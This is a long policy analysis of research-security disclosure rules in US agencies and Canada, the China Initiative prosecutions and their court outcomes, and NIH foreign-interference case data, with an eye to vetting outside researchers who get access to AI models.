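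Much like the Pentagon, the NIH weighs foreign funding, foreign affiliations and membership in malign foreign talent programs. But it reviews a project only when someone suspects or reports improper foreign influence. If a researcher has a foreign financial interest, the NIH may require public disclosure, a change to the research plan, or the sale of some or all of the stake. The Energy Department assesses the risk of each funding call before releasing it. It can attach special terms to a grant or have a researcher removed, and the applicant can ask it to reconsider a removal. The University of Louisville's *Federal Agency Guidance* tells researchers that activities they have disclosed are more likely to lead to a "viable path forward." When GAO reviewed NASA, the agency had no written process for mitigation, and it had dissolved the responsible office in April 2025.

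A scientist with several grants could therefore face several sets of conditions for the same tie, which Keiser said was "just not okay." She was also wary of a common approach because it might settle at the lowest common denominator.

Canada has used a narrower test for university grants since May 1, 2024. Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), the test relies on two published lists, one of sensitive technologies, including parts of AI, and one of research organizations connected to foreign militaries or security services. If a project aims to advance a listed technology, nobody working on it may hold a post at a listed organization or receive money or other support from one. Researchers with a named role must sign a statement that they comply, while students and staff without one must follow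 the rule but don't have to sign.

The computer scientist would have no difficulty in Canada if his summer employer were not on the list. If it were, he could resign and apply, or keep the job and stay off the project. According to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the policy ignores past affiliations out of procedural fairness, does not formally cover talent programs, and does not treat a co-author's affiliation as the applicant's own. However, including a co-author with a listed affiliation in grant-funded work can still breach the rule.

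A Canadian applicant can work out in an afternoon whether she can sign the statement, without guessing how an official will view an honorary title. But a person with a secret reporting contract at an unlisted institute can also sign truthfully, as can someone who resigned from a listed one the day before. Canada checks statements mainly by drawing small random samples of funded grants twice a year, using application numbers so that names don't affect the selection. The samples are too small to catch most false statements.

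### How a form can help

A disclosure form can deter some researchers, lead others to reveal ties that an agency can then manage, and leave evidence against those who lie.

Deterrence works best on people with something to lose. A professor with an awkward foreign contract may end it rather than sign a false statement. Someone sent by a foreign service to steal research will expect to lie, so only the chance of being caught is likely to worry him. That chance varies by agency. GAO found that the Pentagon and NSF routinely compare proposals with public and commercial data, whereas the NIH and NASA do so only after a suspicion or a report. The Pentagon announced further measures in January 2026. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* describes more annual spot checks, a shared store of risk reviews, and work on automated vetting and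 continuous monitoring. These measures rely less on what the researcher chooses to declare.

Agencies and universities can manage only the ties they know about, and the people who declare their ties are mostly honest. Their disclosures can still prevent losses, even when nobody suspects the researcher of anything. For example, a researcher who shows her university a foreign contract may learn that one clause gives the sponsor rights to data from her federal grant, and she can have the clause removed.

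A lie on a disclosure form leaves evidence, which is useful because leaks are hard to prove. A prosecutor has to establish what information left, whether the law protected it and who passed it on. The signed form and the undeclared contract may be enough to show that something was omitted, although the government must still show what the researcher knew. A former White House research security official writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* that the link between concealment and espionage has been hard to establish in court. A disclosure rule lets an agency act without establishing that link. An omission doesn't prove spying, though officials may be tempted to treat it as if it did.

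### What the numbers look like

An example shows how much a declared tie or an omission reveals about an applicant. Suppose 2,000 people apply, and 4 of them intend to leak. Among the honest applicants, 200 have a foreign tie they should report, and 20 of those leave it out by mistake. Of the 4 who intend to leak, 1 reports a tie and 3 hide theirs. A records check later finds 15 of the honest omissions and 2 of the hidden ties.

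| Applicants | Number | Report a tie | Omit a tie | Omissions that the check finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a tie | 200 | 180 | 20 | 15 |
| Honest, without a tie | 1,796 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intend to leak | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 2,000 | 181 | 23 | 17 |

The form flags 181 people, of whom only 1, or about 0.6 percent, is a leaker. An agency that refused them all would turn away 180 honest researchers, 9 percent of the applicants, and would still admit the other 3 leakers. A blank form offers little reassurance either, since 0.16 percent of applicants who report nothing are leakers, compared with 0.2 percent of all applicants.

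The records check flags 17 people, of whom 2 (about 12 percent) are leakers. A quarter of the leakers reported a tie, compared with 9 percent of the honest applicants, so a reported tie is nearly three times as common among leakers. An omission that the check uncovers is much stronger evidence, because it is more than sixty times as common among them. The other 15 people flagged are innocent. Honest applicants outnumber leakers by 499 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more cases than a high rate of deceit among the four leakers.

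The 12 percent depends heavily on the assumptions. If the form were so confusing that 60 honest applicants made mistakes instead of 20, and the check found the same proportion of them, it would flag 47 people, of whom only 4 percent would be threats. If the check instead mistook 1 in 100 of the honest people without ties for someone who had one, it would flag 18 more people, and the share of threats would fall to about 6 percent. Such errors are more likely with romanized Chinese names, because many people share the same spelling.

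The example also assumes that every leaker has a foreign tie. Someone who intends to sell secrets for money, or to publish them out of conviction, may have none. If 2 of the 4 leakers had no foreign tie and the other 2 hid theirs, the form would flag no threats. A check that found one of the two hidden ties would flag 16 people, including 1 threat.

An agency can make the people it flags more likely to be real threats by letting applicants correct their forms before it checks them. Suppose a reminder with plain examples led 16 of the 20 forgetful applicants to add the missing tie, while the leakers added nothing. If the check then found 3 of the remaining 4 honest omissions and the same 2 hidden ties, 2 of the 5 people flagged would be threats. A leaker who did correct his form would at least have disclosed the tie, so the agency could examine it.

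Most people with omissions are innocent, so an agency should start by asking for an explanation. But agency officials told GAO that universities, rather than researchers, usually answer allegations, since the universities hold the grants. Others said that a university may put its relationship with the funder ahead of defending its employee. One said that researchers often learn too little about the accusation to dispute it. NIH officials said that no researcher had ever used the agency's appeal process without going through their institution.

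Real rates are hard to find. The former White House official notes that few examples of serious harm to national security from sharing government-funded basic research have been publicized, which makes it almost impossible to judge how well the rules work. If fewer than 0.2 percent of grant applicants are leakers, a caught omission would be even more likely to be innocent than in the example.

### Whether punishing disclosure teaches concealment

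Critics of strict rules argue that if an agency penalizes people for ties they declare, others will learn not to declare them. A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a researcher cares only about funding and would lose one grant if refused. If she hides a tie and the agency finds out, she loses that grant and is barred from future funding worth two more. Let *d* be the chance that the agency refuses her if she discloses, and *q* the chance that it discovers the tie if she does not. On average, she loses *d* grants by disclosing and 3*q* by concealing, so she is better off disclosing only if *d* is less than 3*q*.

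With a 10 percent chance of discovery, a researcher with a tie does better by disclosing it as long as the agency refuses fewer than 30 percent of those who disclose. If the agency refuses everyone who discloses, the researcher does better by concealing the tie unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. An agency can therefore encourage honesty by treating declared ties leniently, checking more often or increasing the penalty for lying. A heavier penalty also punishes people who made mistakes, unless the agency can tell them apart from liars.

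The Pentagon's original 2023 matrix gave researchers a reason to declare patents from federally funded work that they had first filed in China. It required mitigation if a researcher had left such a patent out of her proposal, but only recommended mitigation if she had declared it. The 2026 matrix requires mitigation either way. The Pentagon still counts a pattern of material omissions against applicants, but a researcher with one such patent now gains less from declaring it.

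Bans need not discourage honesty as much as refusals do, provided the researcher can end the tie. Canada asks her to choose between the foreign post and the grant, so if she declares the post, she can give it up and still get the grant. NSF's planned ban works in much the same way for current appointments. But she cannot resign from a tie that has already ended. The Pentagon's five-year window gives her a reason to hide past money from China, although declaring it usually leads to a condition on the grant rather than a refusal. Hiding a past university post is risky because it probably appears on old papers and web pages, while a private consulting payment is easier to hide. The objection is therefore strongest for past, private payments and weak for public appointments.

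Most researchers do not weigh the odds of getting caught when they fill in forms, and many will tell the truth even if it hurts them. But applicants may also adapt to the rules without lying. Kelvin Droegemeier, who led the White House science office in President Trump's first term, told Keiser that applicants would probably word their proposals to avoid triggering TRUST's mitigation process. Concerning features of the research might then appear only in annual reports, which receive less scrutiny, as Zhang reports. Keiser answered that program officers were increasingly raising possible problems with her office, and that most turned out to be harmless or easy to fix with fuller disclosure.

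Mild treatment takes staff time. NSF funds more than 11,000 proposals a year. If 9 percent of them involved a declared tie, as in the illustrative example, NSF would have about 1,000 cases a year to examine individually. Keiser said her office was "very nervous" about doing this for every grant. A blanket ban takes less staff time, which may be one reason agencies adopt bans even where conditions would protect the research equally well.

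### What a refusal gives away

Applicants can also learn from a security refusal. Since the Pentagon and NSF consider security only after judging the science, an applicant refused on security grounds can infer that reviewers liked the idea. The former White House official argues that an unscrupulous researcher could conclude that a foreign military would want it too. A letter explaining the refusal may show the applicant, or a foreign sponsor, which hidden ties the agency can detect. The sponsor could then send someone with a cleaner record.

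Giving reasons can help leakers, but withholding reasons would hurt more innocent people than guilty ones. In the illustrative example, it would keep 2 leakers uninformed and deny 15 honest researchers the chance to explain themselves. The Pentagon already publishes its matrix and its lists, so a careful spy knows what reviewers look for. An agency can explain which tie concerns it without revealing how it found the tie.

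A refused applicant may also take a good idea abroad. Keiser, explaining why NSF prefers mitigation, said that researchers whose proposals it declined might look for money elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists essay gives two historical cases. In the 1950s the United States detained and deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because officials feared he supported the Chinese Communist Party. He went on to build China's missile and space programs. Erdal Arıkan, whose mathematics became part of 5G wireless technology, returned to Turkey when he could not get American support for long-term theoretical work, and the Chinese company Huawei later developed his ideas.

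Neither case closely resembles a refused grant. The government expelled Qian, which is far harsher than declining to fund him, and Arıkan left for lack of money rather than because of his foreign ties. Both cases are well known because they ended badly for the United States, so they cannot show how often refused applicants take their ideas to a rival. They do show that the loss can be enormous, which is a reason to try imposing conditions before refusing an applicant who brings a valuable idea. That reason is weaker when the valuable secret belongs to someone else, because a researcher who is refused access to a company's unreleased AI model leaves with nothing of the company's that he did not already have.

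## What the court record of the China Initiative shows

A prosecutor has to prove a crime, not just have the suspicion on which an agency can refuse a grant. The Justice Department tried to prove crimes involving undeclared Chinese ties under the China Initiative, which ran from November 1, 2018, to February 23, 2022. Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), a law firm's briefing, calls the program's record mixed.

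Most of the program's cases against academics began before the government had clear disclosure rules. President Trump signed NSPM-33 on January 14, 2021, the same day federal agents arrested Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the program's best-known defendant after Harvard's Charles Lieber. Prosecutors therefore relied on general statutes, including those against false statements to the government and wire fraud. Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property by deceit that use electronic communication such as email, and it carries up to 20 years in prison.

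### Whom prosecutors charged

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so journalists at *MIT Technology Review* built their own database in 2021. They found 77 cases with 148 defendants, 88 percent of whom had Chinese ancestry. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 concerned what the journalists called research integrity, which mostly meant failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding.

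By then 40 of the 148 defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Another 95 still faced charges, but 71 were abroad or missing, so their cases had stalled. Many of the research integrity cases had collapsed. The Wire China, drawing on the same investigation, reported that the department had indicted about 20 academics based in the United States and charged only one with stealing secrets. The charges against the others included grant fraud, false tax returns and hidden affiliations.

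The 88 percent figure cannot show whether prosecutors were biased, because if China's government recruits mainly people of Chinese origin, they would make up most of the guilty as well. A study by the lawyer Andrew Kim for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, is a better test because it also looked at case outcomes. MIT Technology Review reported that Kim examined economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 and found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. If prosecutors had required equally strong evidence against everyone, conviction rates should have been similar. The gap suggests that they brought weaker cases against defendants of Chinese heritage, although part of it could have other causes, such as suspects fleeing to China before trial.

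Kim also found that just under half of the defendants had allegedly stolen secrets to benefit China, far below the share officials had cited to justify the program.

### Anming Hu: what the funder lost, and what he knew

Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first academic to go to trial under the China Initiative. He was the 12th professor of Chinese origin or descent it had charged, according to CSET's *Professor acquittal*. FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku had begun investigating him after receiving information that he belonged to the Thousand Talents program. Hu denied it in an April 2018 interview, and Sadiku believed him. But Hu also mentioned his NASA grants, and Sadiku, who knew little about such grants, then researched them.

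Since 2011 Congress had barred NASA from using its funds to collaborate bilaterally with China or a Chinese-owned company. Hu had a second job at Beijing University of Technology. His contract for 2016 to 2018 required at least two months' work there each year, for about $4,700 a month. He repeatedly answered "no" to a question about outside employment on his American university's annual disclosure forms. Prosecutors argued that he had deceived the university into assuring NASA that it was complying with the ban. In February 2020 a grand jury indicted him on three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements.

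The jury in Anming Hu's trial could not agree on a verdict in June 2021. In September, Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count, explaining his reasons in *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021).

Varlan first considered whether Hu had defrauded NASA. He borrowed an example from another court, in which a man lies that his child is ill so that a neighbor will hurry over and change a dollar into quarters. The man has deceived her but not defrauded her if the dollar is real, because she loses nothing, but he has committed fraud if it is counterfeit. Varlan held that NASA had likewise received what it paid for. Its own investigator testified that the agency was satisfied with Hu's research and that Hu had not stolen its money. No witness said he had taken NASA funds to China or had anyone there working on the grants. Several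 officials did testify that they would have sought legal or supervisory advice if they had known about the Beijing post. Varlan accepted this but held that a lie that only brings about a deal is not fraud unless the liar intends harm.

Varlan then found that Hu would have been acquitted even under a broader definition of fraud, because the prosecution had not proved he knew that the ban covered his job. NASA had issued guidance treating Chinese universities as Chinese companies, but the prosecution could not show that Hu had received it. His grant contracts did not mention universities. The University of Tennessee stated in its training slides that it did not regard its faculty as "entities of China," and one of its staff told him by email that the restriction did not apply to faculty, staff or students. A scientist at a NASA-funded laboratory had warned him to keep Chinese facilities and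 collaborators out of a proposal. Varlan called this perhaps the government's strongest evidence, but the warning concerned joint work on the grant, and there was no evidence that Hu had done any.

Hu's "no" answers were also less clear-cut than they looked. The university's policy gave payments above $10,000 as an example of an interest to disclose, and its provost conceded that a part-time summer job paying less would not be a conflict. Two months at Hu's Beijing rate came to about $9,400. His annual activity reports listed students from Beijing University of Technology and papers that named him as a member of both institutions. NASA's investigator had not read those reports, and Sadiku had not read all of them. A reviewer who compared the university's own records would have found the tie without the FBI's help and could have asked Hu to explain it.

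The Supreme Court has since undercut the first of Varlan's reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains the May 2025 ruling. A painting contractor had won public work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory and the government lost no money, but the justices unanimously upheld the convictions. They held that obtaining money through a material lie is enough for wire fraud, even if the victim suffers no economic loss. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind Tennessee had previously required an intent to cause such a loss.

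A prosecutor with Hu's case today could therefore argue that NASA paid out because of a lie. She would still have to prove that Hu knew the ban applied to him and that the lie was material. The Supreme Court left open how to judge materiality. If a lie is material whenever a reasonable person would attach importance to it, hiding a foreign job would often qualify. If the lie must go to the essence of the bargain, the prosecution might fail when the funder mainly wanted good research. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that under the majority's reasoning, a babysitter who hid her criminal record could face federal charges even if she took excellent care of the children.

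The ruling could also matter outside government grants, because the wire fraud statute protects private victims too. A tester who hid a foreign contract to win paid work from an AI developer might now risk prosecution if the contract would have mattered to the developer.

### Feng Tao: a lie with no decision to influence

Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, had more to hide than Hu. In 2017 he applied for and won a place in the Changjiang Scholar program, a prestigious talent scheme run by China's education ministry. Fuzhou University then sent him a draft contract for a five-year, full-time job. Tao asked a colleague elsewhere whether he could go part-time in Kansas, and admitted that staying silent would be "problematic" if anyone looked into it. He asked a Kansas colleague the same question but said the offer came from Germany. He recruited students for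 a laboratory in Fuzhou and prepared Chinese grant applications. In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of his university's annual form blank, and that December he went to China, where he spent most of his time until his arrest in August 2019.

The FBI heard about him from a visiting scholar who was angry over an authorship dispute. She had demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him as a "tech spy" if he did not pay. When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip accusing him of economic espionage, and later impersonated other people to make further allegations. The FBI found no evidence of espionage.

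It did find the Fuzhou job, and prosecutors charged Tao with seven counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. The case then came apart in stages:

- before the trial, the government dropped one count of each kind;
- in 2022 a jury convicted him on three wire fraud counts and one false statement count, and acquitted him on the other four;
- the trial judge threw out the three fraud convictions, because the government had not shown a scheme to deprive anyone of money or property;
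- in July 2024 an appeals court reversed the last conviction, by two votes to one according to Raymond (2024), in *Kansas researcher wins reversal of conviction in Trump-era China probe*.

In *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), the Tenth Circuit assumed that Tao had lied on a September 2018 form. Because only a material lie is a crime, the judges asked which government decision it could have influenced. The prosecution pointed to Tao's grants from the NSF and the Energy Department. The majority rejected this because his university had applied for the grants in October and December 2017, and both agencies had approved the money before he filled in the form. He had no later applications pending, and the form was an internal university document that never went to the agencies. The dissenting judge thought it enough that funders would want such information when awarding grants, even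 if no award was pending.

The current rules close much of this gap because researchers now certify directly to the agency, and a false yearly certification could affect its decision to keep funding a project. A full-time Chinese post held alongside a full-time American one would probably also count as malign, since it would limit the researcher's capacity to carry out the federal grant.

Tao's case also shows that an acquittal does not establish good conduct. The appeals court did not find that he had been open with his employer. He had planned to work full-time for two universities and misled a colleague about it, which any university would regard as a serious conflict of commitment. His university could have handled that through its own disciplinary process, without deciding whether he was a spy.

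### Gang Chen and the visa cases: unclear questions

Prosecutors charged Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with wire fraud, filing a false tax return and failing to report a foreign bank account. They alleged that he had concealed several advisory and other roles in China when he applied for an Energy Department grant in 2017. They also highlighted about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen, although that money was for a collaboration with MIT, not for Chen.

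In January 2022, a year after Chen's arrest, the government dropped the case and conceded that it could no longer prove the charges. Energy Department officials had told prosecutors that the 2017 application did not require him to list the roles in question, and that the department would have funded him even if he had. Checking with the department before the arrest might have prevented the case.

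Five other prosecutions had failed six months earlier over an unclear question. In 2020 prosecutors had accused five Chinese researchers at American universities, Juan Tang, Chen Song, Xin Wang, Kaikai Zhao and Lei Guan, of hiding links to the Chinese military on their visa applications. The application asked whether they had served in the military. Several of them had worked or studied at military hospitals or universities, where many scientists have a formal military affiliation without being soldiers in the ordinary sense. In a draft analysis, FBI staff questioned whether the wording was clear enough for such people. After defense lawyers received the analysis, the Justice Department dropped all five cases in July 2021, just before Tang's trial was due to start.

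These failures don't prove that the researchers' ties were harmless, and a host laboratory could reasonably want to know about a foreign military affiliation. But the government asked about military service when it wanted to know about affiliation, so an honest scientist could have answered "no." The common forms now in use leave less room for this kind of misunderstanding because they also cover honorary positions.

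### The convictions that stood

Charles Lieber chaired Harvard's chemistry department and was one of the few prominent defendants without Chinese ancestry. Under a Thousand Talents contract, Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month and to provide more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. When Pentagon investigators asked him about the program in 2018, he told them nobody had ever invited him to join. The NIH then questioned Harvard, which relied on his account and gave the agency false information. Jurors also watched a recording of him telling FBI agents that he had brought cash home from China.

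In December 2021 a jury found the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber guilty on all six counts, two for false statements and four for hiding income and a Chinese bank account from the tax authorities. Investigators had asked him direct questions while his federal grants were at stake, so he could not argue that a form was ambiguous or that his answers had no funding decision to influence. The tax charges did not depend on his grants.

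Other academics pleaded guilty. The table gives the main outcomes.

| Researcher | Basis of the conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lies about the Thousand Talents program and Wuhan; undeclared income and bank account | Two days already served, six months' home confinement, fine and repayment of tax |
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State | False statements about Chinese support in connection with NIH grants | 37 months in prison, about $3.8 million in repayments |
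| James Lewis, West Virginia University | Obtaining paid parental leave that he planned to spend working in China | Three months in prison |
| Xiao-Jiang Li, Emory | False tax return that left out Chinese income | One year's probation, repayment of tax |
| Simon Ang, University of Arkansas | Lying to the FBI about patents in China | One year and one day in prison |

Zheng's case came closest to the danger that disclosure rules are meant to address. He admitted lying as part of a scheme to use about $4.1 million in NIH grants to build up China's expertise in immunology and rheumatology, and agents caught him as he was leaving the country. If he had made a complete declaration, the NIH could have refused or restricted those grants. Li and Lewis could have been convicted without any research security rule, because cheating on taxes or paid leave is illegal whether or not the other job is abroad.

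None of the five was convicted of passing on secrets. But their cases show that some scientists knowingly hid large Chinese contracts, which is evidence that prosecutors were not pursuing only paperwork errors. The five did not all have Chinese ancestry, since Lewis and Lieber had none.

### Olsen's review and the closure

Matthew Olsen became head of the Justice Department's National Security Division in late 2021 and soon began a review of the program. He announced the result in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said civil rights groups had told him that the program fueled a narrative of intolerance and bias at a time of rising hate crimes against Asian Americans. He also said scientists had told him that the grant fraud cases were creating a chilling atmosphere.

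Olsen said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven prosecutors' actions, and he did not conclude that they had been biased. He thought it was a mistake to group the cases under one country's name, because this helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct involving China or viewed people with ties to China differently. He argued that the resulting loss of trust endangered security by alienating communities that China's government targets. He also thought that threats from Russia, Iran and North Korea called for a broader strategy.

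His speech did not compare charging decisions by ancestry, so it neither confirms nor refutes the pattern Kim found. He and Kim may both be right, because a prosecutor who sincerely fears Chinese espionage could still find weak evidence more persuasive when the suspect has a Chinese name.

Under Olsen's changes, his division would supervise academic cases closely, weigh the evidence of intent, materiality and a connection to national or economic security, and then consider whether civil or administrative action was more suitable than prosecution. Researchers who voluntarily corrected earlier omissions and settled any agency inquiry would be less likely to face charges. By these criteria, the evidence of intent would have been weak in Hu's case, as would the evidence of materiality in Tao's. Investigators had found no espionage in either case.

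### The theft cases

Defenders of the program thought Olsen had given in to political pressure. *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group*, an article in the conservative Michigan Star, cited Lieber's conviction and eight other cases from 2021 that the department itself listed as successes. Olsen agreed that the threat was real. In the same speech, he cited four recent prosecutions for espionage involving China, and thefts of items ranging from advanced semiconductor technology to seeds developed for making medicines.

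Two theft cases that ended in conviction in 2021 show the kind of case the initiative's defenders had in mind. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical, stole formulas for drink-can linings that had cost their owners about $120 million to develop. She planned to use them in a new company with a Chinese partner, and the project won support from the Thousand Talents program. She received 14 years in prison. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation. His operation invited one of the company's engineers to lecture at a university in Nanjing and paid him for the visit. Xu received 20 years.

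Both cases support asking about foreign ties. The talent award and the paid lecture are the kind of thing a disclosure form covers, and a truthful answer could have alerted an employer. The GE engineer might well have reported a lecture that he believed was innocent, but You had every reason to lie. The form would therefore have been more useful in the engineer's case, since he was being recruited without realizing it.

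The targets in these cases were companies, and the insiders were staff with access to trade secrets, not academics with federal grants. An outside researcher with deep access to an AI model falls between the two groups. She may work at a university and hope to publish, but the developer's secrets are more like GE's than like the results of a NASA grant. The failures of the academic cases therefore don't show that a developer faces little risk, and the theft convictions are weak evidence of how often a visiting academic would betray it.

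### What prosecutions can reveal about leaks

Court cases undercount theft because prosecutors need a suspect they can identify and arrest, and evidence they can use in public. A company may also prefer not to report a theft, and an intelligence agency may watch a spy rather than expose its sources at a trial. Most of the defendants who still faced charges in 2021 could not be arrested, and nobody knows how many thieves went unnoticed.

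The research integrity cases have the opposite problem if read as a count of spies. In Hu's and Tao's cases, where the record is fullest, agents started out looking for espionage, had years to find it and did not. Some of the 20 or so academics may still have passed on secrets that the government could not show in court, since prosecutors sometimes charge a lesser offense when the main one is hard to prove, as they did when they convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax evasion.

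Prosecutors formally accused only about 1 in 20 of the indicted academics of theft. This figure is a rough real-world counterpart to the earlier illustrative example, in which 12 percent of people found to have omitted something were leakers. It is a poor estimate because an accusation is not a conviction, and because the FBI chose whom to investigate, often starting from suspicions of espionage. That should have made spies more common among the indicted than among researchers in general who leave something off a form. On the other hand, the figure misses any spy charged only with a false statement.

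The court record also cannot show how common leaks are, because it does not include how many researchers had similar ties or how many of them investigators had cleared. The program looked only at Chinese ties, so it could not reveal how many leaks came from people with no foreign connection. The cases can support narrower conclusions: theft on behalf of China happens, some academics deliberately conceal Chinese contracts, and a concealed contract is weak evidence of theft unless other facts also suggest it.

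### Attempts to revive the program

House Republicans tried to revive the China Initiative through the budget. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025), listed re-establishing the program among the bill's aims. According to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026), the committee voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 to advance the bill, with an accompanying report that instructed the Justice Department to restore the program's policies.

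More than 80 Asian American organizations campaigned against the instruction, according to Stop AAPI Hate's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations Secure Removal*. Negotiators removed it from the final package. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) confirmed that neither the bill nor its report directed a revival of the initiative. The House passed the compromise 397 to 28 on January 8, 2026, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15 a week later (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations*). The votes were on a large spending deal, so they do not measure opinion on the China Initiative.

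The House Appropriations Committee's summary of the next year's bill, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, did not list a revival of the China Initiative. The committee promised only to sustain research security efforts and proposed $121 million for the National Security Division, an increase of $3.8 million.

A separate bill, H.R. 1468, would write a similar program into law. Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, sponsored it, and a House committee approved it 14 to 9, according to Mandate's *HR-1468-119*, an unofficial bill tracker. The current version would direct the head of the National Security Division to work with the FBI to identify Chinese companies of concern and investigate investments by listed Chinese firms. It would also require an analysis of how China uses AI to steal trade secrets. These provisions focus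 more on companies, hacking and investment than on professors' grant forms. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Some lawyers believe the program has already returned without its name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, said in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Seth, 2026, *China Initiative 2.0*). Fisher described a large rise in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including searches of clients' homes and stops at the border. His evidence comes from his own practice, so it covers only people who needed a defense lawyer. He added that most of the investigations had not led to charges, so no court has tested the suspicions behind them.

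## What agency records show

Funding agencies and universities resolve most suspicions about researchers privately rather than in court, so their files cover many more people than the 20 or so academics whom the Justice Department indicted. The NIH publishes counts of its cases, and GAO reported in October 2026 on how the NIH handles them.

### What the NIH checks

GAO found that the NIH had implemented 14 of 15 federal research security requirements, which cover disclosure, malign talent programs, training and information sharing. The NIH was still working with other agencies on the remaining one, which requires large institutions to certify that they run a research security program.

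The NIH has nearly all the rules in place, but the audit found a basic weakness. The agency relies heavily on what researchers and institutions report, and it still generally checks their answers against outside sources only after an allegation. GAO noted that foreign interference often involves undisclosed conflicts. An agency with these rules can therefore still learn little about people who lie to it.

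The NIH also does not require researchers to disclose all their past affiliations, and it asks about a foreign collaboration only if a significant part of the project takes place outside the United States. If a visiting scientist did all her work on a project in Boston and then took the data home, her American colleague could file a truthful, complete form without mentioning her.

Agencies do more checking in their programs for small companies. Five of them examined more than 28,000 small-business proposals in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026), which summarizes GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*. That is about 6 flags for every 100 proposals. A flag is only a reason to look further. The rate would probably be lower among NIH grantees, because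 companies have foreign investors and suppliers that professors do not. But agencies that examine proposals as they arrive will find ties they would miss if they waited for an allegation.

### Allegations and their outcomes

From 2017 through 2025, the NIH received 697 allegations of possible foreign interference involving people on its awards. GAO reports that the agency found disclosure violations in 264 cases, or 38 percent. The NIH or the researcher's institution took action in 223 of them, about a third of all allegations, for example by barring the person from working on awards. Neither acted in the other 41.

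Some of the remaining 433 allegations may have been true. Patricia Valdez, who oversees integrity in NIH-funded research, told a House committee that the NIH closes most allegations without contacting the institution (*Protecting American Innovation*, 2026). A closed file may mean that the scientist had disclosed everything, or only that staff found nothing wrong in the documents they had.

The NIH's own tables, in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026), show allegations against 721 scientists up to June 12, 2026, and 273 cases in which the agency contacted the scientist's institution. The percentages in this table are shares of the cases from each source.

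| Who raised the concern | Cases | Serious violation | Undisclosed talent award | Scientist dismissed or resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 110 (81%) | 50 (37%) | 47 (35%) |
| The scientist's institution | 85 | 75 (88%) | 41 (48%) | 46 (54%) |
| FBI | 53 | 51 (96%) | 49 (92%) | 29 (55%) |
| All | 273 | 236 (86%) | 140 (51%) | 122 (45%) |

A serious violation here means the scientist left out a grant, a talent award, company shares, a patent or another financial conflict. Only 10 cases ended with no violation found, and 26 were still under review. The 86 percent rate is high partly because the NIH contacts an institution only after NIH staff have seen signs of a problem. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary researchers conceal something on their forms.

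NIH staff started half of these cases themselves, after noticing discrepancies between grant documents and published material. This check needs no informant, but it misses talent contracts that never appear in print. That may be why FBI referrals involved a hidden talent award much more often than the cases NIH staff found.

Valdez and colleagues count disclosure violations (undeclared jobs, money, awards and patents) and have no category for leaked information. Three of the 721 scientists, Charles Lieber, Xiao-Jiang Li and Song Guo Zheng, were convicted, none of them for passing on secrets. The government also settled three civil cases under the False Claims Act, two with the Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan and one with the Cleveland Clinic. Some of the other scientists may have leaked information, but the published counts contain no evidence either way.

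Institutions repaid or agreed to repay the government about $39.6 million in 55 cases, and Justice Department actions in 6 of those cases accounted for $17.7 million. These sums reflect grants that the NIH might not have made, or might have made on other terms, if it had known about the foreign support. They don't measure leaks, because they don't include the value of any research that went abroad early.

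Peer review is the part of the NIH's work most like handling secrets, because reviewers read other scientists' unpublished ideas in confidence. The NIH has removed 214 of the 273 scientists from reviewing. It has said that some of its cases involved breaches of peer review rules, but the tables combine everyone it removed, so they do not show how many broke confidentiality and how many only failed to disclose a job.

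### Mistakes, lies and a falling caseload

Some omissions were innocent, and universities share the blame for them. Between October 2020 and January 2021, the health department's inspector general surveyed 617 institutions with NIH grants. According to The Washington Times (2022), 69 percent did not require their researchers to disclose at least one kind of foreign interest or support that federal rules covered. Many scientists in those years may therefore have left out a tie that their employer never asked about.

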